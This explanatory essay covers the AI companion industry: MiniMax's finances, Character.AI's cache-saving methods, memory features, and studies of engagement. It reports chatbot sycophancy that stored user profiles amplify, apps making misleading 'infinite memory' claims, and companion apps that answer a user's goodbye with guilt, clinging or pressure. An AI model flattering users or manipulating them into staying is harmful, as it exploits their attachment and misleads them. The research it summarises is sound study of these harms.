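Talkie and Xingye may have helped MiniMax attract its investors. The two apps had 20 million monthly users in 2025, nearly three quarters of the company's audience, and a young developer with few customers needs evidence of demand. MiniMax also told investors that consumer feedback helped it improve its products quickly. Both effects are plausible, but the accounts do not show how large either was.

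Advertisers supplied $14.6 million of the companion apps' $19.5 million income in 2024, and 60% of their income in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax's largest customer in 2024 was almost certainly an advertising network, because it paid $9.4 million, more than the whole enterprise business earned that year. Paying users of the companion apps spent about $5 each on average in the first nine months of 2025, while paying users of Hailuo spent $56.

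Forecasters did not expect MiniMax's shift to business customers. In April 2026, analysts expected consumer products to supply most of the company's growth and $3 billion of its $5.8 billion in revenue by 2030, according to S&P Global (2026). In August, founder Yan Junjie announced that annualised revenue, meaning the current pace projected over a year, had passed $800 million. About 80% came from business customers, up from about 30% a year before, according to Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). Consumer products could still catch up by 2030, but MiniMax's own plans suggest otherwise. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) listed Talkie and Xingye among its consumer products, but its August business review and outlook discussed coding, agents, office work and video, and named neither app.

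### How Character.AI made long conversations cheap

Character.AI had tens of millions of users who paid very little and talked at great length, so it had a strong reason to make each reply cheap to generate. It described its methods in a June 2024 engineering post, most of which Park (2024) reproduces in *Character.AI*.

The main expense was memory. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each new token its attention layers use two sets of numbers from every earlier token: a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information it contributes. Servers store these numbers in a key-value cache in the graphics processor's memory so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with every message, and the average message on Character.AI came with a history of 180 messages.

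Suppose a model has 48 attention layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values per token, with 128 numbers in each key and value. If each number takes up 16 bits, the cache for a conversation of 8,000 tokens, or about 180 messages of 45 tokens each, needs about 1.6 gigabytes. Fifty such conversations would fill a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, leaving no room for the model itself.

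Character.AI first shared keys and values within each layer. A layer contains many attention heads, each of which relates words in a different way. In most open models of the time, small groups of heads shared a set of keys and values. Character.AI used multi-query attention, in which all the heads in a layer share one set. This made the cache eight times smaller, and would bring the imaginary conversation's cache down to about 200 megabytes.

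It then limited five of every six layers to the last 1,024 tokens, while the sixth still looked back over the whole conversation. The company found this made little difference to its test scores, including a test of finding one fact in a long text. In the example, the average layer now stores about 2,200 tokens instead of 8,000, and the cache falls to about 54 megabytes.

Neighbouring layers also shared their keys and values, which shrank the cache by another two to three times, to around 20 megabytes. Finally, Character.AI stored the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which left about 10 megabytes. It trained the model with the same rounding so that it would behave the same in use. The company claimed only that the cache shrank more than 20-fold before the 8-bit storage. The reduction in the example is larger because the shortened view saves more as a conversation gets longer, which suited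 companion chats well.

A smaller cache also made it practical to keep each conversation's cache between messages. Chat services used to discard the cache after replying and recompute it from the whole history when the user wrote again. Character.AI copied it to the server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than a graphics processor's, and dropped the conversations that had been idle longest when space ran out. When a new message arrived, the server reused the longest stretch of the conversation it had already processed and computed only the rest. This works even when a user has edited or deleted a recent message, because the earlier part still matches. The company also sent each conversation back to the same server, where its cache was stored.

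Character.AI's servers found what they needed in the cache 95% of the time. The company reported that its serving costs had fallen 33-fold since late 2022, while it handled more than 20,000 requests a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. It did not separate the effect of its own methods from that of cheaper or better hardware, so its methods may account for only part of the drop.

### Who else used these ideas

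Most of these techniques originated outside Character.AI. Noam Shazeer invented multi-query attention at Google in 2019, before he co-founded the company, and other researchers had published work on attention over a shorter window of text by 2020. Two academic teams worked on the tree-like cache and on sharing the cache between layers at about the same time as Character.AI. The company contributed by combining the techniques in a product with a huge audience and showing that quality held up.

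Researchers at Databricks, a data company that also trains general-purpose language models, built test models that combined the shortened view with caches shared between layers. *Inference-Friendly Models With MixAttention* describes the design as closely related to the one in Character.AI's post, and reports that it used much less memory and ran faster without doing worse on short or long texts. Similar dated acknowledgments are missing for the influence of adult websites on online payments.

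In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's research and hired 32 of its researchers, including the whole team that trained its base models, according to ZenML, a software company that summarised a talk by a Character.AI engineer. Shazeer was among those hired. In March 2025 Google released Gemma 3, an open-weight model in which five of every six layers attend only to the previous 1,024 tokens and the sixth attends to the full context, the same pattern Character.AI described in its post. Character.AI's work may have influenced this design, but Google's previous Gemma model had already mixed the two kinds of layer before the deal, so Google may have settled on those numbers through its own tests.

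Coding agents have since created the same problem on a larger scale, because an agent that works on a program for hours also rereads a long history at every step. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact*, heavy use by agents drove the work that lets servers move the caches of mixed-attention models into ordinary memory. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* reports that storing the cache in 8 bits doubled the amount of text its servers can hold in memory for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, from about 686,000 tokens to 1.37 million.

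Companion demand made Character.AI solve a widespread problem early, and other developers learned from its solution. Without Character.AI, the rise of agents would almost certainly have forced developers to find the same methods, perhaps a year or two later. These methods made existing abilities cheaper to provide but did not make the models more intelligent.

### How role-players helped open models read further

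Hobbyists contributed in a different way. In early 2023 most of them ran Meta's LLaMA on their own computers, and it could take in only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. This severely limited role-play. A character's description might use up a third of those tokens, and the start of a scene would drop out of the model's input within a few pages.

While training SuperHOT, a LLaMA add-on for erotic role-play, a hobbyist called kaiokendev found a way to raise LLaMA's context limit to about 8,000 tokens. LLaMA tracks word order by rotating the numbers in each token's key and query, which the token uses to search the keys of earlier tokens. The angle of rotation is the token's position multiplied by a fixed speed, and different parts of the key rotate at different speeds. The difference between two tokens' angles indicates how far apart they are. A model trained on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens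 has not been trained on the angles for position 5,000, so its output there becomes incoherent.

The fix was to squeeze the new positions into the old range. Multiplying every position by 2,048/8,192, or one quarter, gives the token at position 8,000 the angle that position 2,000 used to have. All the angles then fall within the range the model was trained on, but neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a step apart instead of a full step. The model adjusted after a short round of extra training, for which kaiokendev used about 1,200 examples. The code change took a couple of lines.

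Meta's own researchers had the same idea independently. Chen, Wong and colleagues published it in June 2023 as position interpolation and used it to extend LLaMA's context window to 32,768 tokens with fewer than 1,000 steps of additional training. They acknowledged that they had learned of kaiokendev's post just before releasing their paper. Meta explained why the method worked and tested it properly on larger models, so SuperHOT gave hobbyists the idea only slightly sooner.

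The hobbyists' next method has lasted longer than plain interpolation, which squeezes all distances equally and so blurs the short ones that a model uses to tell neighbouring words apart. Within days, bloc97, a member of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, proposed stretching the slow rotations, which track long distances, and leaving the fast ones almost unchanged. This worked without retraining. Later that year, Bowen Peng, the researcher behind that account, and his colleagues developed the idea into a method called YaRN, which DeepSeek used to extend its V3 model to 128,000 tokens.

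Role-play deserves some credit for this work, though it is hard to say how much. SuperHOT was openly a role-play project, but r/LocalLLaMA also attracted programmers and people who wanted to summarise documents, and they needed longer contexts just as much. The hobbyists improved what people could do with models on their own machines, but they did not extend the limit of what AI could do, because commercial developers were already well ahead. In May 2023, a month before SuperHOT's 8,000 tokens, Anthropic offered a version of Claude that could read 100,000 and promoted it for business documents.

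### Voices and characters since 2025

OpenAI removed most of the delay from its AI voice conversations in May 2024 with GPT-4o, which it built for a general assistant rather than a companion product. Companion companies might seem more likely to have developed fast, natural speech first, since a pause of several seconds disrupts a conversation with a friend more than a request for a weather forecast. Early voice modes chained together three systems, one to transcribe the user's speech, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud, and each waited for the one before. GPT-4o is a single model that handles sound directly, and its average response took about a third of a second, compared with 2.8 seconds or more for the older chain. OpenAI's demonstrations of it still leaned heavily on charm and flirtation.

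In early 2025, Sesame, an American start-up that wants to build a personal companion, went further on how a voice sounds. Its speech model uses the earlier conversation to choose tone and timing, so the voice can sound hesitant or amused at the right moment. Sesame publicly released a small version built on Meta's Llama design and an audio-compression system from the French laboratory Kyutai. Demand for companionship shaped this product, but its components came from general research.

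Models made for role-play follow a similar route. A machine-written summary of MiniMax's 2025 results presentation, in 業績會第一現場's *MINIMAX Full-Year 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast*, lists M2 Her, a language model that MiniMax offers for role-play and character conversation. Judging by its name, it is a variant of M2, which the company designed for coding and agents, so the companion product inherited the coding model's abilities. Character research has produced its own tests, such as CoSER, which Wang and colleagues built in 2025 from conversations in 771 well-known books, but the leading laboratories do not compete on any test of this kind.

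### Why coding now pulls harder

Character.AI once trained its own models from scratch, which let it build its memory-saving design into them. After the Google deal it no longer had the team to do so. A 2026 case study by the chip maker AMD describes a production system at Character.AI that runs Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2025. The study is marketing for AMD's chips, but it indicates that the best-known companion company was using another firm's general-purpose model, some distance behind the best available, for a service that answered more than a billion requests a day.

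AMD describes processors as Character.AI's largest operating cost, and the company credits the new system with halving the cost of each token. When users chat for hours without paying, a company has little reason to buy more intelligence than they notice. Character.AI's earlier decisions fit this pattern. According to ZenML, its engineers adopted multi-query attention after checking that it did not reduce user engagement much. That test makes sense for an entertainment product, but it would not show whether the model had become worse at mathematics.

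Businesses will pay more for a better model. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's paying enterprise customers spent an average of $6,167 each, as much as about 1,200 paying users of the companion apps. They also use far more computing. A companion's output is limited by how fast its user can read, perhaps 20,000 tokens in an hour of steady reading for most people. An agent can split one task among many requests and work through the night. Caijing's *MiniMax B 端收入增7倍 公司半年收入达去年全年1.5倍* (2026), an article supplied by the company, reports that demand from agents was growing faster than MiniMax's users or messages, and that MiniMax processed 20 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January. Huxiu's *不等超级应用了，MiniMax改卖Token* (2026) concludes that MiniMax has stopped waiting for a hit app and now sells tokens.

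MiniMax's computing budget has shifted with customer demand. Yan told investors that text models were the company's highest priority and received about four times as much training capacity as video models, according to Yicai. He named cybersecurity and chip design among the next promising uses because the tasks are valuable and the results are relatively easy to check.

Ease of checking matters because developers now improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. A computer can grade millions of programs automatically by running tests, but it can't grade a comforting conversation that way. Developers can ask another model to judge the conversation, which trains in that model's preferences, or they can measure how long users keep talking, which may reward flattery. Companion demand gives developers plenty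 of data but a poor measure of success, so even a companion business with much more money might advance reasoning less than a coding business would.

Staying in character for weeks, reading moods and choosing the right tone are capabilities too, though coding tests don't measure them. Companion developers probably lead in some of these skills. But there is little evidence that they have passed them on, and general assistants already hold warm, fluent conversations with people who never use a companion app.

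### Early customers and changed expectations

Role-players were among the first heavy users of open-weight models and helped create an audience for them. Developers such as DeepSeek came to have many role-players as users. AI in general did not depend on them as early buyers, because ChatGPT reached about 100 million users within a few months of its release, mostly through ordinary questions and homework. They were not MiniMax's first customers either, since about 100 enterprise clients supplied most of its revenue in 2023.

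MiniMax's prospectus gives one example of legislation influencing deployment norms. California, New York, Maine and Utah had passed laws on chatbots, and MiniMax told investors it was adding disclosures and safety features to Talkie to comply with California's. It described these as ordinary updates to the app and expected no serious effect on its business.

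## Is companionship the reason AI products remember their users?

Companion apps had persistent memory before ChatGPT did, meaning they kept information about a user and used it across separate conversations. By October 2017, Replika was learning its users' habits, hopes and fears from their messages, according to WNYC's *Talking to Myself* (2017). Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had first built a chatbot from the texts and emails of a friend who died in a car crash, and other bereaved people began asking for one too. ChatGPT had nothing comparable until February 2024, but it was only fourteen months old then, which makes the companion apps' lead less impressive.

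### How a product remembers

Within a conversation, an app resends the earlier messages, but only as many as fit in the model's context window. Once the conversation outgrows the window, or the user starts a new conversation, the app needs another way to carry information over.

One way an app can remember its users is to keep a running summary. Every so often, it has a model condense the older messages into a few paragraphs, and sends those in place of the messages. Each new summary condenses the previous one and the messages since, so a detail left out once is usually lost for good.

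Another way to remember users is to save separate facts about them. The software developer Willison (2024) describes in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* how the first version of ChatGPT's memory did this. The model wrote notes with a tool named "bio", which OpenAI had given it, and the notes were included in the context of later conversations. Users could read the notes in their settings and delete them one by one.

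Somebody who talks to a companion every night may soon have too many notes to send to the model with each message. Many products therefore add retrieval, which selects the notes relevant to the latest message. Suppose Ruth, who uses a companion app, writes in early March that she hasn't spoken to her sister Joan since their father's funeral. The app has a model extract anything worth keeping and saves a one-line note about the estrangement. It also runs the note through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

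In late April, Ruth writes that her cousin is getting married in June and she doesn't know whether to go. The March conversation is no longer in the context window. The app turns her message into a list of numbers and compares it with the list for each stored note, usually by cosine similarity. To calculate this, it multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result near 1 means the texts are closely related, and a result near 0 means they have little to do with each other.

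Real lists have a thousand numbers or more, but this example uses three, which stand roughly for family, food and work. Ruth's new message might be (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) and the note about Joan (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which gives a score of 0.76 / (0.86 × 0.91), or 0.97. A note that Ruth is vegetarian, at (0.1, 0.9, 0.1), scores 0.46, and one about her night shifts, at (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), scores 0.26. If the app uses only the best match, it adds the note about Joan to the prompt, along with the character's description and Ruth's recent messages.

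The note changes the model's most likely reply but not the model itself. Without the note, the model would probably ask Ruth why she is unsure, but with it, the model can ask whether Joan will be there. To Ruth, that may feel like talking to a friend who has remembered her trouble for seven weeks. The note can also become outdated. If Ruth and Joan made up in April and Ruth never mentioned it, the app would still retrieve the note about their estrangement.

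Not every product needs the retrieval step. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini seem to put a fixed set of notes into the context at the start of each conversation. Replika mixes approaches, telling users that they can see some memories in a tab while others belong to a deeper system that draws on patterns in their whole conversation history.

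### Who released memory, and what they said it was for

The dates and purposes below come from WNYC, Verdict's report on OpenAI's first announcement, a later OpenAI statement reproduced in Willison's *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025), Wang's *Character.AI Enhances User Experience with Chat Memories Feature* (2025), and Mistral AI's *Make Memory work for you* (2025).

| Date | Product | What it kept | Purpose |
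|---|---|---|---|
| By October 2017 | Replika | Speech patterns, habits, hopes and fears | To become a likeness of the user |
| February 2024 | ChatGPT | Notes that users could view and delete | More relevant responses |
| April 2025 | ChatGPT, paid plans | Information from all past chats | Writing, advice and learning |
| May 2025 | Character.AI | Key facts that users enter about themselves or a character | More immersive, personal conversations |
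| September 2025 | Mistral's Le Chat | Memories, in a trial version | Fitting the way people work |

Character.AI extended some form of memory to all its users in May 2025, but subscribers already had pinned and automatic memories.

Companionship can't be the only reason AI products remember their users, because assistants that few people use for company have memory too. Anthropic, for example, added memory to Claude for business teams before individual subscribers. Mistral, a French company that makes general-purpose models, quoted a user who wanted "a hammer, not a friend". People who use an assistant for work also need memory, so that they don't have to explain the same project every morning.

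People also want memory in products meant for neither work nor companionship. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, some participants used a version that remembered readings from their wearable devices. About 41% of them praised its memory or its use of data, compared with 14% of those who used the ordinary version. One user of the ordinary version asked, unprompted, for a chatbot that could find patterns in past conversations. Both groups wanted the chatbot to remember more of what they had told it.

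Companionship appears to have had somewhat more influence in the research literature than in the product announcements. Retrieval came out of work on answering factual questions, but some of the first people to apply it to personal history were building characters. MemoryBank, an influential memory system from 2023, was demonstrated with a companion chatbot called SiliconFriend. *Memories for Virtual AI Characters*, by Landwehr, Doggett and Weber, describes a similar pipeline that condensed text into memories and retrieved them when a character needed to reply. Pulipaka and colleagues write that MemoryBank's design has since become standard in commercial agents. This is better evidence of influence than anything linking Replika to ChatGPT. Still, the big assistants adopted the simple method of pasting notes into the prompt, which engineers could easily have thought of without any interest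 in companionship.

Sam Altman's comment on the April 2025 release sounds closer to companionship than OpenAI's official statement does. According to Stan Ventures, he was excited about "ai systems that get to know you over your life". But one post is weak evidence of a motive, and a lifelong assistant would also be useful to people who only want help with practical tasks such as taxes.

AI memory may have encouraged companionship more than the reverse. Memory built for writing and planning helped make ChatGPT usable as a partner, since an assistant that forgets past conversations makes a poor one. Companies would have built persistent memory for work and everyday errands even without companion apps, probably at about the same time. Companion apps have had more influence on how companies sell memory.

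### Memory for sale

Replika's App Store listing puts "better memory" first among the improvements in the app's biggest update since 2017. Character.AI later let users pin important messages so that they carry over into future chats, and added a display that warns users when a character's memory is filling up. Subscribers get twice as many pins, according to Blockchain News.

Storychat, a role-play service, prices memory most openly. Its user guide lists a base capacity of 8K (presumably tokens) for free users, 16K, 32K and 64K for the three paid tiers, and up to 1M for anyone who spends more credits. These prices partly reflect real costs, because a model that rereads 1M tokens before replying processes 125 times as much text as one that rereads 8K. Storychat tells users that their allowance runs down faster as they turn memory up, and shows an estimated cost before they send a message.

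Other companies are less careful in what they say about memory. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) recorded themselves using five popular companion apps in November 2025, and two researchers independently annotated most of each recording. The persuasive designs they found included misleading claims in Linky, Nomi and Replika about what characters could do, including claims of "infinite" memory. Paradot told a user that it was creating memories, but showed a pitch to upgrade when the user clicked to see them.

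An app that claims infinite memory may store nearly everything a user says and still fail to recall much of it. Someone who exchanges 2,000 words a day with a companion produces about a million tokens of text a year, which takes up about as much space as one phone photo and costs almost nothing to keep. But the model can use only what fits in its context window, and the app may retrieve the wrong notes. Rauh and colleagues' sessions were too short to test how well any of the apps remembered.

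AI products other than companion apps also sell memory. When ChatGPT began drawing on past chats in April 2025, only paying customers got the feature, and free users were limited to saved notes. Paradot's pitch is different because the app offers to sell people a record of their own disclosures just after they learn that the record exists.

### What a profile does to a model's answers

The note about Joan helps a companion ask a good question, but it could also bias an answer. If Ruth asks whether she was wrong to ignore Joan's birthday, a model that has just read several notes about how Joan hurt her may take Ruth's side. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with or flattering users when they need a correction.

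Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American college students ask a chatbot whatever they normally would for two weeks. They then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The researchers counted how often a model failed to suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

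The profile raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The full history raised it by 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. For Llama 4 Scout, the history raised the rate by 25 points and the profile had no significant effect. Neither had a significant effect on GPT 5.1. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, mattered more than the information about the user.

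In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran a much larger test and counted agreement only when the user's claim did not deserve it. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each generated to suit a particular invented user. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised undeserved agreement by 7 percentage points on average, from about one reply in five. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message, the increase was only 2.4 points.

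Jain and colleagues found that a short profile had more effect than a full history on most of the models they tested. This may be partly because a profile puts a person's identity and opinions in a few sentences right beside the question, while a long transcript scatters them among recipes and homework.

It is less clear how much the contents of the profile matter. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), only 5.5% of sycophantic cases were specific to a profile, meaning that the same question triggered sycophancy with no more than a quarter of the invented users. Most cases appeared with most profiles. This seems to conflict with Meta's finding that a stranger's profile had almost no effect. The questions may explain the difference, since Meta matched each message to one user.

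Pulipaka and colleagues found a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on questions where a user's stored beliefs should not have affected the answer. They built the test by searching for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, so the figure reflects hard cases and is a poor guide to ordinary use. They also tested for leakage, in which a note about one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another, and found a median failure rate of 53%.

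Memory can clearly make a model more sycophantic, but the results for GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus suggest that it doesn't have to. Companion companies tend to run cheaper models, which may be more susceptible, though none of these experiments tested a companion app.

### Memory and attachment

Memory had much less effect on people than on models. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly chose whose model could access earlier chats, and separately varied how warm and relationship-seeking the model was.

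Participants noticed the memory, rating it 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without it. It did not make the model more engaging or likeable to them, and it had no effect on their emotional or social health. Memory moved them 3 points on a 100-point scale towards seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool, while a warmer model moved them 14. Among models without memory, participants rated warm ones as more personalised than cold ones, so some of what users take for memory may be friendliness.

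Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people seek relationship advice from a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model received a summary of earlier sessions for one group, a survey-based profile for another, and neither for the third. Closeness to the AI rose in all three groups, with average scores of 4.18, 4.22 and 4.16. Neither form of personalisation led people to accept more of the impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

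The study also found hints of smaller effects. The rate at which users revealed personal information grew faster when the model had memory, and these users accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions. Akbulut and colleagues treated both comparisons as exploratory, and with so many outcomes, a few are likely to look significant by chance. Users in the memory group became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but so did those in the group without personalisation, so memory was probably not the cause.

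Both trials gave people an unfamiliar chatbot and ended within a month. If memory fosters dependence mainly by giving people something to lose, the trials were too short to detect that effect.

When the companion app Soulmate closed, most of the users the researcher Jaime Banks studied described the loss as a death, and some tried to recreate their companions on other services, according to *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026). They valued the companion's personality, memory and name more than the app. The ChatGPT users Lee and colleagues interviewed also moved companions to other services after model updates changed the companions' behavior.

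Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found the same concerns in posts that appeared to come from teenagers. They narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities to 3,930. In 584 of those, about 15%, the writers described how a company's decisions about updates, subscriptions, filters or data affected their attachment.

Some users worked to make up for memory limits. One kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten, and others saved prompts or copied old conversations into new accounts. Attachment also led one user to keep renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable, and another to consider spending money they did not really have. Model changes could undo users' efforts without warning. After one update, a user compared the change to an unwanted breakup, and another spoke of a character as dead because its personality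 had changed.

Namvarpour and colleagues argue that these decisions turn emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence. This is plausible because users who leave lose the hours they spent rebuilding a shared history. But the researchers chose posts partly by searching for words about attachment, distress and overuse, and used a language model to judge which ones seemed to come from teenagers. Their study can't show how common the pattern is, or whether memory limits caused any of it. People who were already dependent may have been more likely to save their chats.

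### Deleting, controlling and moving memories

Apart from legal limits on memory for minors, most of the safeguards under discussion would give users more control over what products remember about them. The most familiar is deletion, which takes more work than people might expect. If Ruth had told ChatGPT about Joan, she would have to delete both the saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned Joan to remove that information. OpenAI also tells users to remove the information from the memory summary, other chats, stored files and connected apps. It may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

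When OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, turning it off did not delete what ChatGPT had already saved, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out enhanced memory for ChatGPT*. Now, when a user turns off memory of past chats, OpenAI schedules the information remembered from them for deletion within 30 days.

Replika advises users to delete memories only when necessary, because the companion may lose its ability to recall certain details. The advice is accurate, but it also benefits Replika, because its customers stay for the shared history.

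Controls over how a product uses memory could reduce sycophancy as well as protect privacy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out the profile when a question calls for factual correction. Such questions are hard to recognise. Ruth's question about the birthday, for example, is a request for both comfort and an honest opinion. Developers also have to reduce sycophancy without making the model ignore its notes. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore included 100 questions that require memory, and found that GPT-5.2, the model with the fewest failures, was not the best at using memory when it helped.

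Namvarpour and colleagues propose a "companion harness", a layer of software around the model. It would select the notes relevant to the current conversation, record why the app kept each one, and let users inspect, correct, export or delete them. Users could also pause a companion without losing its history, or reset only part of what it knows. Most of the components already exist, but companies have little commercial reason to combine them in a way that makes it easier for users to leave.

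Portability, the right to take a companion's history to another service, would address that lock-in. The notes are ordinary text, so they are easy to move, but the companion's manner of speaking comes largely from the underlying model, which the company keeps. One user in the Reddit study said they could recreate a character on another service, but it would not feel like the same companion. Portability would therefore protect Ruth's record of what she had said about Joan better than it would protect the character she had said it to.

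Each export also creates a privacy risk by putting another copy of intimate disclosures somewhere else. Namvarpour and colleagues add that owning the record might deepen a user's attachment or make a loss feel more personal, and they recommend testing user-controlled memory against company-controlled memory.

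## Do companion businesses profit from emotional attachment?

A subscription business would lose money by letting customers take a companion's history to a rival, because more of them would cancel. If an app charges p dollars a month and a fraction c of its subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber pays p/c dollars before leaving. At $10 a month, that is $100 if 10% cancel each month and $125 if 8% do, so the lower rate is worth as much as raising the price to $12.50 without losing more subscribers. The same two-point drop is worth more when cancellations are already rare, since a fall from 4% to 2% raises the average from $250 to $500.

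The formula leaves out the cost of serving subscribers, which can rise with attachment. Suppose one $10 subscriber's replies cost the company $4 a month, so it keeps $6 a month for ten months, or $60. If the subscriber grows attached, the monthly cancellation rate might fall to 8%, but the subscriber might also talk 50% more and raise the cost to $6. The company would then keep $4 a month for twelve and a half months, or $50, which is $10 less than before. A business that charges a flat fee profits most from customers who are attached enough to keep paying but don't use the service heavily.

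Longer sessions can carry more adverts. An app funded mainly by advertising, as MiniMax's Talkie and Xingye were in 2025, therefore profits from long sessions whenever an hour of adverts brings in more than an hour of replies costs to generate.

Companion companies do not publish separate cancellation rates for attached and unattached users, so outsiders can't directly measure what attachment is worth to the companies. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes apps whose sessions last as long as those of games but which lose many users over time, so the companies have many cancellations to prevent.

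### Training on what keeps people talking

A company can act on this incentive by designing what its screens and characters do when a user tries to leave. It can also train a model on signs of engagement, so that the model learns what works without anyone choosing a tactic. In the early days of the industry, Chai, an app where people talk to characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, published an unusually frank account of training a model this way.

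In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues started with a version of GPT-J, a small open-weight model, trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They added a much smaller "reward model" to judge the chatbot's replies, without retraining the chatbot itself on engagement. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

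The reward model learned from users' behavior in millions of earlier conversations. A reply counted as good if the user kept talking after it, and as bad if the user pressed the button for a different reply. Nobody had to read or rate the conversations, which made the method cheap.

Irvine and colleagues then ran a 30-day test on new users, comparing one group with no reward model to three groups with reward models trained on different signals. They measured retention, the share of users still using the app after a given time.

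| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 of every 100 new users would have stayed anyway, the best reward model kept about 13.

The training signal that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. Users seem to have come back mainly because the app sent fewer annoying replies, many of which were probably incoherent or out of character because GPT-J is a weak model. Much of the 30% gain in retention may therefore reflect a better product, and training on engagement does not have to exploit users.

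The results also suggest that the cancellation rate changes over time, whereas the arithmetic above assumes it is constant. The gain in retention grew with the logarithm of time, rising about as much between day 5 and day 25 as between day 1 and day 5. Irvine and colleagues took this as a sign that users leave at a steady rate, which the reward model lowered. But a steady rate would have made the gain grow much faster in the later weeks. The pattern fits better with users becoming less likely to leave the longer they have stayed. If so, p/c overstates the value of a new subscriber and understates the value of one who has stayed for a year.

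### What the apps say to a goodbye

Counting further messages as success becomes a problem when the user is trying to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found that users told the chatbot they were leaving in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the longest conversations. Unlike closing a browser window, saying goodbye warns the app before the user leaves.

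The researchers tested how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. They had a language model play the user through four exchanges of small talk and then say goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two coders judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to be emotionally manipulative, along with 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across the five. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The most common type, about a third of the manipulative replies, suggested that the user was leaving too soon.

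The audit doesn't show why the apps gave these replies. Users write many of the characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction may play a clingy partner without the company instructing it to. Chai, the company known to have selected replies for engagement, had the lowest rate of such replies among the five, though the audit came about two years after its experiment. Flourish's app gave none, which shows that a company can avoid them.

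De Freitas and colleagues next tested whether the replies kept people talking. They paid 1,161 American adults to talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant then received one of six replies based on the audit and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges with an imaginary company's companion and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

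| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user leaves | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

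Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one, but not because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, while anger explained many of the extra messages that followed the other replies. Of the people who wrote back, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite, some of them reassuring the software or offering to talk later. If someone responds to the grabbed arm with "Are you threatening me?", a reward model trained only on whether the conversation continues would score that message as a success.

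These gains are commercially small. The most effective tactic kept paid participants chatting for about a minute and a half longer, and nobody tracked whether they came back. The tactics also didn't depend on attachment. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. De Freitas and colleagues have shown that people find it hard to ignore an unfinished sentence, even from a chatbot they have just met. It seems likely that people who love a companion find it harder, but the researchers have not shown this.

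### Pressure built into the app

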